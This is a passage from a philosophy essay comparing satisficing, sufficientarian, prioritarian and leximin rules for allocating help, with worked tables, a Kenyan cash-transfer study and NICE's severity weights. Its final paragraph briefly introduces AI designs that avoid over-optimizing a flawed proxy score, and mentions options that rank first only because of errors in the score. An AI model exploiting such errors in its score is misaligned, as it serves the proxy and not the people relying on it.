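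His later paper makes the more damaging objection that the rule is also too lenient. He starts from a case of Joe Horton's, in which a building is collapsing on two children. A passer-by can do nothing, save one child and have his arms crushed, or save both and have his arms crushed. Most people think the passer-by may stand back, but must save both if he goes in. Chappell's rule gives this answer as long as the two rescues are equally hard.

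Slater then adds that the second child has a cold, which the passer-by would catch, so that saving both is very slightly harder. Saving one child is now the best option available at that level of effort, so the rule permits the passer-by to leave the second child to die. The same problem arises whenever doing nothing is permissible, one option yields 10 units of good for 5 of effort, and another yields 10,000 for slightly more effort. The rule can permit the easier option even if it includes a murder. Chappell had written that nobody may do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount, so the rule fails by his own standard.

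An obvious repair is to treat roughly equal efforts as equal. Slater imagines a donor for whom giving any amount from £50 to £99 takes about the same effort, but giving £100 takes noticeably more. The first £50 saves a child, each further penny does a tiny bit of good, and £100 saves two children. If she is thinking of giving £50, the repaired rule requires her to give £99, which saves one child and buys some toys, even though one more pound would save a second child. If she must reconsider what slightly more effort would achieve each time she raises her gift, she may never be allowed to stop.

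Slater also considers comparing an option's extra good with its extra effort. He finds this promising, since a child's life is worth catching a cold, but he thinks it fails for people with unusual motives. Suppose a woman can reach either a sandbag or a gun, but would lose both legs either way, so she is permitted to stay where she is. She hates Bob so much that going for the sandbag would take vastly more willpower than going for the gun. The extra good of sparing Bob is then small compared with the extra effort, so she is permitted to shoot him. Measuring the effort a typical person would need would avoid this result, but Chappell argued for counting effort because it tracks what is hard for the actual person.

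Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, builds a theory on this comparison and drops the limit on burdens altogether. When one option is both better and more burdensome than another, he divides the difference in good by the difference in burden:

ratio = (good of *a* − good of *b*) ÷ (burden of *a* − burden of *b*)

An act is permissible if every better alternative is more burdensome and its ratio of added benefit to added burden falls below a threshold. In the soup example, moving from staying at home to bringing soup and talking has a ratio of 40 ÷ 4 = 10. Moving from there to daily visits with exercises has a ratio of 32 ÷ 4 = 8. If the threshold is 10, the woman must bring the soup and stay to talk but needn't come every day. If it is 8, she must come every day.

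Weber gives two cases against a fixed limit. In the first, a man has a spare bouquet that his elderly neighbour would quite enjoy, but it is raining and his chair is comfortable. Delivering it is well within anyone's limit, yet Weber thinks nobody should blame him for staying put, because so little is at stake. In the second, a man stuck on a railway line can save himself only by blowing up a crowded train. He has to let himself be killed, even though no burden could be greater. Chappell might answer that a man who would kill a trainload of people lacks adequate concern, so his limit rises. But then the theory of blame determines what he must do, and the limit is just adjusted to match.

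Having no limit brings back some of the demands that satisficers hoped to escape. If each €50 saves a life and the first €50 is worth giving, then apparently the twenty-first is too, and the donor could end up with nothing. Weber replies that giving €50 hurts the donor more as her money runs out, so the ratio falls even though each gift still saves one life. He also mentions Ulla Wessels's idea of a "bulk discount", which raises the required ratio for people who already carry heavy burdens, but thinks it unnecessary.

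Weber's theory has more trouble with killing. He says that if he and a stranger both need a drug to survive, and the stranger has it, he is not permitted to kill the stranger to get it, but his formula doesn't support that verdict. One person dies either way, so if their lives are equally valuable, sparing the stranger produces no extra good and means that Weber dies. Classical utilitarianism has the same problem. And if burdens are measured in willpower, Weber's theory still permits the woman who hates Bob to shoot him.

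Chappell argues in a paper on deontic pluralism that killing is more often blameworthy than letting die because it usually shows much weaker concern for others. A killer is normally well aware of his victim and ignores a vivid need, whereas people who fail to give to charity are usually not thinking of anyone in particular. On this view, most murders are impermissible even without a basic rule against killing, but there is room for exceptions that many people would reject.

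### Whether permission makes morality less demanding

Case argues that lowering the threshold for acting permissibly may give the benefactor no relief. He asks readers to imagine a burdensome law that nobody enforces and everyone ignores. The law still requires a great deal, but nobody would worry about it. In his view, a moral theory is demanding because it implies that people have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things. A satisficer and a maximizer can agree that the woman has most reason to visit every evening, and disagree only about whether it would be wrong not to.

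Scalar consequentialists rank acts as better or worse without calling any of them permissible or wrong. Slote explored the idea in 1985, and Alastair Norcross later became its best-known defender. On this view, giving £500 is better than giving £400, and there is no further fact about which gift is enough. This avoids the problem of where to set the baseline, but Case thinks it leaves morality just as demanding. If the badness of murder gives people as much reason to avoid it as its wrongness would, as Norcross holds, then the badness of leaving people to starve gives them equally strong reason to hand over their spare income.

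A satisficer can reply that blame matters, because the woman can have most reason to visit every evening without her neighbour being entitled to resent it when she doesn't. Case doubts that this makes a theory less demanding unless being blamed is itself a burden or gives people an extra reason to act. Chappell and Weber give up the position Case attacks. Both accept that people have most reason to do the best, and use satisficing only to decide when someone deserves blame for falling short. Chappell also adopts the scalar view that acts are better the more good they do, and counts anything short of minimal decency as wrong.

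Bradley's objection defeats Slote's baseline for outcomes. The version of satisficing that withstands it requires people to do as much good as they can for the burden they take on, but excuses them from burdens that are too heavy for the good they would do. Weber's ratio is the better way to decide which burdens are too heavy because it handles the case of the child with the cold, though it still needs something like Chappell's account of blame to rule out murder. This version of satisficing limits the benefactor's burden but not the recipient's good. If the bin is no nearer than the neighbour's letterbox, the woman must deliver her spare concert ticket, even though the neighbour already has enough. If the letterbox is a long walk away in the rain, the burden of the walk is the only thing that may excuse her.

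## Sufficientarianism: what matters is that everyone has enough

Sufficientarianism bases its limit on how well off the recipient is rather than on the benefactor's burden. It holds that what matters most in distribution is that each person has enough, so the woman first needs to know how well her neighbour's life is going.

Frankfurt's 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal* set out his doctrine of sufficiency, the view that having the same amount of money doesn't matter as long as everyone has enough. He was arguing against people who think it bad in itself for some to have more money than others. Suppose ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are only forty units. If they share it equally, each gets four units and all ten die, but if eight people get five units each, those eight live.

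The example shows that equal shares can be disastrous, but it doesn't favour sufficientarianism over maximizing, since a maximizer would also save the eight. The medicine also has a natural cut-off, because a sixth unit does nobody any good. Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, imagines people who need 100 pills to be free of severe pain and could use extra pills only as decoration. Utilitarians, egalitarians and prioritarians would all care about the hundredth pill, each for their own reasons. A sufficientarian has to say that the threshold of enough matters in itself, even for goods that remain useful above it.

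Frankfurt defined enough in terms of money. A person has enough when she is content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more money than she has, even if she is lonely or in pain. According to a review of his 2015 book *On Inequality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Frankfurt did not oppose policies that reduce inequality, and he denied that his arguments had any political implications. Deveaux (2017) questions his phrase "the moral innocence of economic inequality" by citing research on inequality's harms, including OECD warnings about growth and social mobility. Frankfurt could accept those findings and reply that the harms matter, not the gap itself.

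### The three theses

Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) separated two claims in Frankfurt's view, and Liam Shields later proposed a milder alternative to the second.

- The positive thesis: it is especially important that people have enough.
- The negative thesis: once people have enough, no further distributive rule applies.
- The shift thesis: once people have enough, the reasons for benefiting them further change.

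According to Timmer's *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (2021), writers on both sides usually define sufficientarianism as the positive thesis plus one of the other two.

The negative thesis rules out equality and priority for the worse off as aims above the sufficiency threshold, but it doesn't imply that benefits above the threshold are worthless. Knight points out that even Frankfurt's doctrine allows maximizing total well-being as a goal secondary to sufficiency.

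Shields defined the shift as "a discontinuity in the rate of change of the marginal weight of our reasons". Suppose the line is at 60 on a scale of 100. Someone might give a weight of 100 to raising a person from 0 to 1, 99 to the next step, and so on down to 40 at the line, then 40 to every step above it. The weight never jumps, but it stops falling at 60. A prioritarian view on which the weight falls steadily over the whole scale has no such shift.

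### Chocolates, fine wine and compassion

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, arrived at a threshold by looking for faults in prioritarianism. On a scale where 101 is the best possible life, he gave a weight of 100 to raising someone from 1 to 2, 99 to the next step, and so on down to 1 for the last. Relieving the pain of ten people at level 1 would raise them to 51, which is worth (100 + 99 + … + 51) × 10 = 37,750. Giving 15,000 people at level 98 a really good chocolate each would raise them to 99, which is worth 3 × 15,000 = 45,000, so this weighting favors giving the chocolates. Different weights would change only the number of chocolate eaters needed for that result.

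A prioritarian can respond by letting additional beneficiaries count for less when they are well off, so that no number of chocolates outweighs the pain. Crisp then offered the Beverly Hills case, in which a benefactor can give fine wine either to 10 Rich people at level 80 or to 10,000 Super-rich people at level 90, and each recipient would gain 2 points. If additional well-off people count for little enough, the benefactor should give the wine to the 10 Rich people. Crisp found this absurd. He thought that even if the groups were the same size, there would be no reason to favour the Rich, because at that level only the total benefit matters.

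Crisp explained the threshold by appeal to an imagined impartial spectator who puts herself in the place of everyone affected. She feels compassion for people who are badly off, but only up to a certain level of well-being. Non-trivial benefits to people below that threshold have absolute priority over any benefits to people above it, and they matter more the worse off the recipients are. Above the threshold, nobody has priority. The spectator would still want a flourishing person with a bad headache to have a painkiller, but Crisp attributed this to ordinary benevolence.

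Crisp accepted some awkward results. If the threshold is 25, raising one person from 22 to 24 is better than raising any number of people from 26 to 100. If the threshold is 5, giving a contented dog at level 3 better biscuits for life takes priority over relieving the considerable pain of a thousand people at level 6. Crisp was prepared to take even this seriously, since an impartial spectator might not favour her own species. Raising the threshold to 10 would help those thousand people, but the same problem would then arise for people at 11.

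Larry Temkin replied to the Beverly Hills case in *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003). According to Knight, Temkin objected that the labels make readers think of money, and people with different fortunes may be equally happy. He also suggested that readers may feel neither group deserves wine while others in the world are starving. Crisp answered in *Egalitarianism and Compassion* (2003) that his figures stood for well-being and that he had not set the case in our world.

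Knight offers a cleaner case, in which only two people exist, one at 999 and the other at 1,000, and they are the two most advantaged people who have ever lived. He thinks there is slightly more reason to help the first. Crisp would see no more reason to help one than the other, and neither philosopher offers much of an argument to someone who doesn't share his intuition. Knight then supposes that the one-point gap exists because someone, now dead, racially discriminated against the first person. It seems right to make up the loss, but a sufficientarian could say that victims of a wrong are owed redress however well off they are.

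### The hospital's donation

Casal's best-known objection is that sufficientarians are indifferent to unfairness among people who already have enough. She imagines a hospital that gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a lavish donation of rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best of world cinema, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. This looks unfair, but sufficientarians can't easily explain why if no distributive rule applies once everyone has enough.

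Some sufficientarians can object to the administrators on other grounds. Yitzhak Benbaji holds that benefiting someone has special importance only if she is badly off, and that among people on the same side of the line we should choose the option with the greatest total benefit. A film costs no more to show to a full room, and a patient probably enjoys her tenth delicious dinner in a row less than another patient would enjoy a first. Under Benbaji's rule, the administrators should therefore usually spread the donation around. Either choice would be acceptable only if concentrating the luxuries did exactly as much good as sharing them, and the administrators should favour the lucky few if those patients happened to enjoy luxuries more.

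David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen defend indifference to inequality among people who have enough. They hold that people have enough when they are free from duress, meaning pressure against succeeding in any central area of life. Inequality can create such pressure. Casal also complained that some children inherit contacts and opportunities while others inherit little more than a name. If jobs go to people with contacts, Axelsen and Nielsen can say that the other children don't yet have enough. Robert Huseby, who defines enough by contentment, similarly observes that it may be harder to be content when many others are much better off.

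This reply covers many real inequalities, but as Knight says, it would answer the whole objection only if every inequality above the threshold left someone with too little. The patients who miss the films are under no duress, so Axelsen and Nielsen have to say that the administrators' choice, however petty, is not unjust.

Shields gives a simpler answer, which is that the shift thesis allows distributive rules above the sufficiency threshold as long as the reasons that apply there differ from those below it. The hospital could give absolute priority to medicine and then share the luxuries equally. Casal's objection therefore defeats the negative thesis, or at least makes it harder to defend, but does not affect the positive thesis.

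### One person at 99

Knight himself objects that most sufficientarians ask too much on behalf of people below the line. They give lexical priority to having enough, so the smallest gain below the line outweighs any gain above it. He gives four cases in which having enough means having 100 units of the relevant good.

| What is at stake | Option Knight prefers | Option that gives everyone enough |
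|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | A at 200, B at 99 | A and B both at 100 |
| Number of people | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | Saints at 200, sinners at 99 | Saints at 100, sinners at 200 |
| Fairness above the line | A and B at 200, C at 99 | A at 300, B and C at 100 |

In the second case, lexical priority would favour the one person at 99 even if the ten people were ten billion. In the third case, the saints work tirelessly at socially useful jobs, while the sinners have lounged about or burned down their own houses. Knight supposes that the saints deserve 200 units and the sinners 90. The fourth case is a problem even for someone who, like Shields, allows a rule of equality above the line, because sufficiency, if it has lexical priority, settles the choice before that rule applies.

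Crisp could reply that a gain from 99 to 100 is too trivial to have absolute priority. Knight answers that a tiny increase in size can make a trivial gain nontrivial, and such an increase can hardly turn a benefit that counts for almost nothing into one that outweighs all benefits to people above the threshold.

Huseby considers absolute priority an advantage because it keeps benefits to people at the top from outweighing benefits to the worst off. Without it, he says, enough minor disappointments could outweigh one person's excruciating and lasting pain. Knight replies with the example of an airport that wants to replace a shabby terminal. The new terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but building it would probably cause a handful of serious injuries. Knight thinks building it is permissible. He adds that sufficientarians can't excuse the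 injuries by saying the builders chose a risky job, since sufficientarians hold that people should have enough even when their own choices have left them with less.

Knight recommends weighted sufficientarianism, which gives extra but limited weight to benefits below the line. Benbaji and Shields also make room for limited weights. The weight has to be chosen with care. Suppose each unit below the line counts for 101 and each unit above it counts for 1:

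A at 200, B at 99: (199 × 101) + (100 × 1) = 20,199

A and B both at 100: 200 × 101 = 20,200

The second option still wins by a single point, but with any weight under 100, the first option wins. Crisp's chocolates then become a problem again, because if benefits simply add up, enough small pleasures above the line will outweigh any agony below it. Knight accepts some trade-offs of this kind and suggests that giving less weight to additional well-off people could prevent the worst of them. He also admits that defenders of a weighted view have more to justify than their rivals do, including where the line is, how much priority the worse off should have, and how much extra weight the line itself should carry.

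### What the line is for

In *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, Segall asks why crossing the sufficiency threshold should make the world better. He borrows an example from Paul Weirich, supposing that a spoonful of caviar would give a hungry homeless person exactly as much satisfaction as it would give a wealthy gourmet. Sufficientarians prefer to give it to the homeless person, but they can't say that it would do her more good.

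A sufficientarian may have to choose against someone's interests. Suppose Bob has one of two equally likely conditions, and his guardian must choose a treatment before the doctors know which he has. A well-being level of 20 counts as enough. Treatment X would leave him at 21 in either case. Treatment Y would leave him at 19 if he has the first condition and at 30 if he has the second, for an expected level of 24.5. Nobody else is affected, and Segall thinks Y is plausibly better for Bob. But if any gain below 20 outweighs any gain above it, the guardian must choose X.

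Segall says that egalitarians and prioritarians also sometimes prefer an outcome that is better for no one, but that they can name a value that explains the preference. Egalitarians appeal to fairness, and prioritarians hold that a unit of well-being has more value the worse off its recipient is. Segall considers desert, virtue, autonomy, priority and fairness, but finds none that would give a line its special importance. Priority explains why the homeless person should come first, but it would also apply above the line. Fairness might explain a line if duties of fairness ended there, but why they end there would then need explaining.

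Segall doubts that Crisp's appeal to compassion can explain why it is better for people to have enough. If a poor man strikes gold and rises above the threshold, the outcome is better, yet nobody has shown compassion. This objection overlooks that Crisp's compassionate spectator ranks outcomes however they come about, and would presumably be glad that the man found gold. The harder question for Crisp is why the spectator's special concern should stop at a threshold instead of gradually diminishing as people become better off.

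Segall limits his conclusion to claims about how good outcomes are, and says that it doesn't refute sufficientarianism as a view about what people owe one another. Such a view gives a better answer in Bob's case. If the choice were between leaving two people at 21 each and leaving one at 19 and the other at 30, the person facing 19 could complain that others had left him with too little so that somebody else could have more than enough. Bob isn't competing with anyone, so his guardian can let him take the chance. On this reading, the line is used to settle conflicts between people's claims and doesn't mark a jump in the value of a life. A benefactor deciding whom to help needs the line only for that purpose, although she still needs a reason to think that claims change there.

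### What to do once everyone has enough

None of the three theses implies that a benefactor should stop once everyone has enough. Timmer argues that a sufficientarian can combine a threshold of enough with almost any rule for distributing benefits above it, including equality, priority to the worse off, or maximizing well-being.

Stopping at the line makes sense on two further assumptions. The first is that above the line, more of the good can't make anyone better off in a way that matters to justice, a possibility Nielsen has explored. The second is that a benefactor's only reason to help is to meet claims of justice. The neighbour who would enjoy a concert is a counterexample to the second assumption, and also to the first if her enjoyment matters to justice.

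Crisp calls utilitarianism one plausible view of what to do above the line, and Benbaji adopts it. On this view, the woman should give her neighbour the ticket because it would do some good, and if two flourishing neighbours both want it, she should give it to the one who would enjoy it more. If she follows a prioritarian rule instead, she should give some priority to the one whose life is going less well.

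The choice between these rules rarely arises while other people have too little. Suppose again that the ticket costs £5 and the woman hasn't bought it yet. If the same £5 would make a nontrivial difference to somebody below the line, then under Crisp's principle she should give that person the money, even if the concert would give her neighbour far more pleasure. She needs a more detailed rule when nobody below the line can gain, or when several people need the same £5.

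## Sufficiency, priority and leximin as rules for allocating scarce help

Suppose a charity helps four people. Ada's well-being is 2, Ben's is 8, Cleo's is 9 and Dan's is 14. A level of 10 counts as enough. The charity can afford only one of four plans.

| Plan | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: help Ada | 6 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| X: help Ben and Cleo | 2 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Y: help Dan | 2 | 8 | 9 | 26 |
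| Z: help Ada and Ben | 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 |

The charity needs a rule for ranking the plans. If wᵢ stands for the well-being of person i, the main candidates are these:

- Total: choose the largest Σ wᵢ.
- Priority: choose the largest Σ g(wᵢ), where g rises with well-being, but more and more slowly.
- Leximin: choose the plan with the highest lowest level. If plans tie, compare the next lowest level, and so on.
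- Headcount: choose the plan that leaves the most people with wᵢ ≥ 10.
- Total shortfall: choose the smallest Σ max(0, 10 − wᵢ).
- Squared shortfall: choose the smallest Σ max(0, 10 − wᵢ)².

| Measure | W | X | Y | Z | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 37 | 36 | 45 | 38 | Y |
| Priority, square roots | 12.02 | 11.48 | 12.34 | 12.14 | Y |
| Priority, natural logarithms | 8.71 | 7.94 | 8.23 | 8.75 | Z |
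| Leximin (lowest level) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 | W |
| People with enough | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | X |
| Total shortfall | 7 | 8 | 11 | 6 | Z |
| Squared shortfall | 21 | 64 | 69 | 26 | W |

Plan Y has the highest total because Dan gains 12 points, while no other plan adds more than 5. It makes no difference to a maximizer that Dan already had the most.

### How much priority

Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* set out the priority view. On this view, a benefit to Ada matters more because she is at 2, and it would matter just as much if Dan didn't exist. Parfit compared people who are badly off to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. An egalitarian has some reason to welcome a disaster that lowers Dan to Ada's level, since it removes an inequality, but a prioritarian has none.

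The function g applies to well-being, not money, so the extra weight it gives is in addition to the greater benefit a poor person usually gets from a pound.

The plan the priority rule selects depends on how sharply g bends. With square roots, Dan's gain under Y is worth √26 − √14 = 1.36. Under Z, Ada's gain is worth 0.82 and Ben's 0.33, or 1.16 together, so Y is best. With logarithms, Dan's gain is worth 0.62 and the gains under Z are worth 1.14, so Z is best. With g(w) = −1/w, which bends more sharply still, W is best. A prioritarian might therefore choose W, Y or Z. As g bends more sharply, the priority rule comes closer to leximin.

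But she can't choose X. Compared with X, Z gives Ada 3 more points and Cleo 1 fewer. Anyone who thinks a point for Ada counts at least as much as a point for Cleo must prefer Z.

Leximin ranks W first because Ada ends up at 6 instead of 5. The size of other people's gains doesn't matter as long as Ada remains the worst off, so W would still rank first even if Z raised Ben, Cleo and Dan to 1,000.

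### Counting heads or measuring gaps

X is the best plan by headcount because Ben and Cleo are close to the line and need little help to reach it. Ada is so far below it that W, which triples her well-being to 6, still leaves her short of 10 and doesn't raise the count. Even a plan that took her from 2 to 9 wouldn't raise it, yet a plan that pushed her down to zero to bring Cleo up to 10 would. A headcount makes sense in Frankfurt's medicine case, where four units save nobody and five save a life, but well-being rarely depends on reaching a threshold like that.

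Ada's gains count again if we measure how far each person falls below the line. Total shortfall is 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 under Z and 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 under W. Every point below the line counts equally, so Z does better because it provides 5 such points and W provides 4. Squaring the gaps gives large ones much more weight. W then does better, because it cuts Ada's squared gap from 64 to 16, which is a larger reduction than Z achieves for her and Ben combined. Neither measure counts Dan's gain.

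In a commentary on Torbjörn Tännsjö's book *Setting Health-Care Priorities*, Zameska describes Tännsjö's sufficientarianism as a priority rule that gives no weight to gains above the threshold. If the charity uses square roots but ignores everything above 10, Dan's gain no longer counts and the best plan becomes Z instead of Y.

Zameska prefers to keep the headcount and add tie-breakers. The benefactor first minimizes the number of people below the line, then minimizes their total shortfall, and only then considers well-being above the line. For a fixed group of people this still leads to X. Richard Arneson objects to rules of this kind with a case in which millions of people live in conditions like those of a concentration camp. A benefactor can either raise them all almost to the line or give one person just below it a tiny benefit that takes her across. The rule requires the benefactor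 to help the one person.

Zameska finds this deeply counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are at least as bad, and illustrates this with a case from Yitzhak Benbaji. A deadly disease will kill 100,000 young people in two days. The same money can cure one of them or give all of them one very pleasant day, and the pleasant days add up to more well-being than the cure. A prioritarian has to choose the pleasant days, because the patients are all equally badly off and the later part of the cured patient's large benefit counts for less. Zameska's rule saves the one patient, but only because the cure takes her over the sufficiency threshold. If it left her just short, the rule would break the tie by total shortfall and choose the pleasant days.

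### Conditions that single out a sufficiency rule

Economists often study a rule by finding a short list of conditions that it alone satisfies. Anyone who rejects the rule must then reject at least one of the conditions. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, did this for the headcount, measuring well-being on a scale from 0 to 1. They showed that a complete and consistent ranking satisfies the following four conditions if and only if it counts the people above some line.

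- Monotonicity: if some people gain and nobody loses, the result is no worse.
- Separability: people who are equally well off under both options don't affect the choice between them.
- Prioritarian threshold: there is a level such that having everyone exactly at it is better than having one person below it and all the others equal to one another, however high they are.
- Absolute individual improvement: suppose option A is better than option B. If one person rises to the very top of the scale in A, then B doesn't become better than A, whatever happens to that person in B.

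In a case with two people and a line at 0.5, the prioritarian threshold condition implies that (0.5, 0.5) is better than (1, 0.25). Raising the second person to 1 in both options gives (0.5, 1) and (1, 1). Absolute individual improvement then implies that (0.5, 1) is at least as good as (1, 1), and monotonicity implies that (1, 1) is at least as good as (0.5, 1). The two are therefore equally good, so moving the first person from the line to the best possible life adds nothing. Together, the conditions imply Frankfurt's indifference to what happens above the line, although none of them mentions it.

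Absolute individual improvement is the easiest of the four conditions to doubt. Suppose A gives two people levels of 0.8 and 0.3, and B gives them 0.2 and 0.6. A utilitarian prefers A, with a total of 1.1 against 0.8. If the first person's level then changes to 1 in A and 0.9 in B, the utilitarian switches to B, with a total of 1.5 against 1.3. The condition forbids this switch, which means the second person must give up 0.3 so that someone already thriving can gain 0.1. Alcantud and colleagues don't defend the headcount, and say their result can equally be a reason to reject it.

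They also derive it from a more attractive idea, which they trace to John Stuart Mill's harm principle. If one person becomes better off in both options, or worse off in both, and nobody else is affected, society shouldn't reverse its ranking to that person's disadvantage. This noninterference condition can replace both monotonicity and absolute individual improvement. But Mariotti and Veneziani had already proved that only a ranking that follows one person's interests can satisfy noninterference and also count every change that benefits everyone as an improvement. Adding a tie-breaker to the headcount can make it sensitive to such changes, but the resulting rule violates noninterference.

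Another repair uses two lines, a low one for a minimally acceptable life and a high one for a satisfactory life. The charity first maximizes the number of people who reach the low line, then the number who reach the high one. With lines at 5 and 10, all four people reach the low line under both W and Z, and the charity chooses Z because two people reach 10. If the low line is raised to 6, it chooses W.

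Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, start from conditions that rule out the headcount. One is strong Pareto, on which an outcome is better if somebody gains and nobody loses. Another is absolute priority, on which the benefactor first compares how outcomes affect people below the line and considers everyone else only to break ties. In the resulting family of rules, each person below the line contributes g(wᵢ) − δ, where g is concave, as in prioritarianism, and δ is at least as high as any value g takes below the line.

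One rule in this family adds a fixed penalty K for each person below the line to the sum of squared shortfalls. The scores to minimize are 21 + 3K for W, 64 + K for X, 69 + 3K for Y and 26 + 2K for Z. W is best if K is below 5, Z if K is between 5 and 38, and X if K is above 38. As K grows, the rule approaches the headcount. A sufficientarian who accepts these conditions still has to decide how much crossing the line matters compared with getting closer to it.

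Bossert and colleagues also cover policies that change how many people exist. They use a critical level, the level of well-being at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, and prove that it can't lie below the line of enough. If the line were at 10 and the critical level at 8, adding someone at 9 to a group of badly off people would be an improvement. By absolute priority, the original group plus two people at 9 and 10 would then be better than the original group plus the same two people at 11. This violates strong Pareto, because the two people are worse off in the first case and nobody is better off.

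Some of their rules avoid two conclusions that trouble population ethics. One is that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The other is that adding people with miserable lives could be better than adding people with lives worth living. But avoiding both requires setting the sufficiency threshold at a neutral life, one no better for the person than having no experiences, which is a low standard for having enough. Anyone persuaded by Knight's case of the ten people at 200 and one at 99 will also reject absolute priority from the start.

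### What people choose

John Harsanyi argued that self-interested people who didn't know which share of income they would receive would choose to maximize the group's utility. John Rawls argued that they would choose the difference principle, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) thought that neither philosopher could settle this by introspection, so they ran experiments. They asked groups to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before members knew their own positions. In further experiments, participants worked under a redistribution scheme so that the researchers could test whether people still accepted it once they knew their earnings and whether it affected how much they produced.

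The groups often chose a compromise that guaranteed everyone a minimum income and maximized the average subject to that guarantee. For the charity, a floor of 5 rules out X and Y, and Z has a higher average than W. A floor of 6 leaves only W, while a floor of 2 rules out nothing, so the charity would choose Y, which has the highest average. Unlike a headcount, a floor protects Ada, because the charity can't leave her below it in exchange for lifting Ben and Cleo.

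These choices are harder to interpret as evidence about morality. *Biases in choices about fairness* (2015) points out that when a participant doesn't know which position she will occupy, the share of people in each position is her chance of ending up there. She may therefore choose a floor to insure herself, without thinking that badly off people have a stronger claim to help.

Health surveys often give respondents a choice between allocations. Comerford et al. (2023), in *Public preferences to trade off gains in total health for health equality*, report two decades of research suggesting that the public would accept less total health to reduce inequality. They cite American officials who wanted Moderna to slow enrolment during the pandemic so that more volunteers would come from minorities. A willingness to give up some total health counts against simple maximizing, but it doesn't show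 which rule people prefer instead. Someone who chooses W over Y might be an egalitarian, a prioritarian, a follower of leximin or a sufficientarian who squares the gaps.

Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, use a related method for questions about population. Each participant makes allocations under three experimental conditions, and the researchers estimate participants' ethical preferences from these choices.

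### Cash for poor households in Kenya

Unlike the charity, real benefactors have to estimate what each plan would achieve, and they often simply help the poorest. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) asked whether helping the poorest does the most good.

The researchers used data from a trial in 653 villages in western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in villages chosen at random. The sum was worth 75% of an average household's yearly spending. They interviewed the households again between 9 and 31 months after the scheduled start of the transfers. They then applied a machine-learning method to data on 4,749 eligible households, using 16 characteristics, such as household size and assets, to predict how poor each household would be without the money and how much the money would help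 it. To limit overfitting, they predicted each household's outcomes with a model trained on other households.

They then compared the half of the sample predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to benefit most, though some households belonged to both. Without the transfer, consumption per person was 45% lower in the poorest half than in the half that benefited most. But the transfer raised household consumption by 64% more in the half that benefited most. Household size was the best predictor of both poverty and benefit. Larger households were less poor per person and gained more, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a risky venture. Very young and very old household heads were more common among the poorest.

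To weigh need against benefit, Haushofer and colleagues used a formula of the same type as the priority rule, valuing consumption of y per person at (1 − e^(−αy)) ÷ α. The higher α is, the more an extra dollar counts for poor people compared with richer ones. At α = 0, only the total matters. At α = 0.015, the highest value they tried, the formula matches the preferences of someone who would take a certain $33 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A planner who had to choose one of the two halves would switch to the poorest half only when α was near 0.015. For consumption, the switch came at the α that matches a certain $36. If she could choose any mix of households, then even at 0.015 between 41% and 64% of those she chose would be outside the poorest half, depending on whether she measured income, assets or consumption.

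In the *American Economic Review*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) concluded that targeting by deprivation alone isn't attractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

This doesn't show that prioritarians should stop caring about the poorest. The formula applies to consumption, so its curve may reflect that money does less good as people get richer, and a prioritarian would give the worse off further weight. Everyone in the sample was also poor enough to live under a thatched roof, so choosing among them is more like choosing between Ada and Ben than between Ada and Dan. If all of these households stayed below the sufficiency threshold, a sufficientarian who wanted to minimize total shortfall would send the money where it raised consumption most. A follower of leximin would send it to the poorest, however little it helped them.

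The pattern was also weaker for food. On an index of problems such as skipped meals, the transfers helped both halves about equally, though total food consumption rose roughly twice as much in the half that benefited most. The study also followed a single payment for less than three years. Haushofer and colleagues warn that choosing households by benefit could deepen existing inequalities, since some disadvantaged households, such as those headed by widows, seemed to gain less. They suggest that poorer households may need longer support or a different kind of help, so a cash programme that excludes some of them could be part of a wider policy that includes them.

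### Severity and total benefit in health care

Health systems often combine several of these rules. Alcantud and colleagues see sufficientarian thinking in two-tier systems such as Canada's and, increasingly, Britain's, where everyone has access to basic care and people with additional insurance can get more. Officials must still decide which treatments to fund for everyone.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, compares the quality-adjusted life years a treatment produces with its cost. Since 2022 it has given these years extra weight when the patients are severely ill. It measures severity by how much healthy life patients are expected to lose under current care, compared with other people of the same age and sex. The weight is 1.2 if they lose at least 12 quality-adjusted years, or 85% of the years they would otherwise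 expect. It rises to 1.7 if they lose at least 18 years, or 95%.

The percentages matter for older patients. A 30-year-old who could have expected 45 more quality-adjusted years and now expects 20 loses 25, which qualifies for the higher weight. An 80-year-old who could have expected 6 and now expects 0.2 loses only 5.8, but that is 97% of the years she could have expected, so she qualifies too.

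The result is close to a priority rule, except that the weight rises with severity in steps rather than along a smooth curve. Ten quality-adjusted years for patients in the most severe group count as 17. A treatment that provides those ten years therefore ranks above one that costs the same and provides 15 years to patients with mild illnesses, but below one that provides 18.

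## AI designs that limit how hard a system optimizes

The charity with its four plans and the officials at NICE both score their options and prefer the ones that score best. This works well if the score is right, but if it is only a proxy, an option may rank first because of a mistake in the score, as the sweets and flattery did in the home-care service. Some AI researchers have therefore looked for ways to use a flawed score without always choosing the top option.

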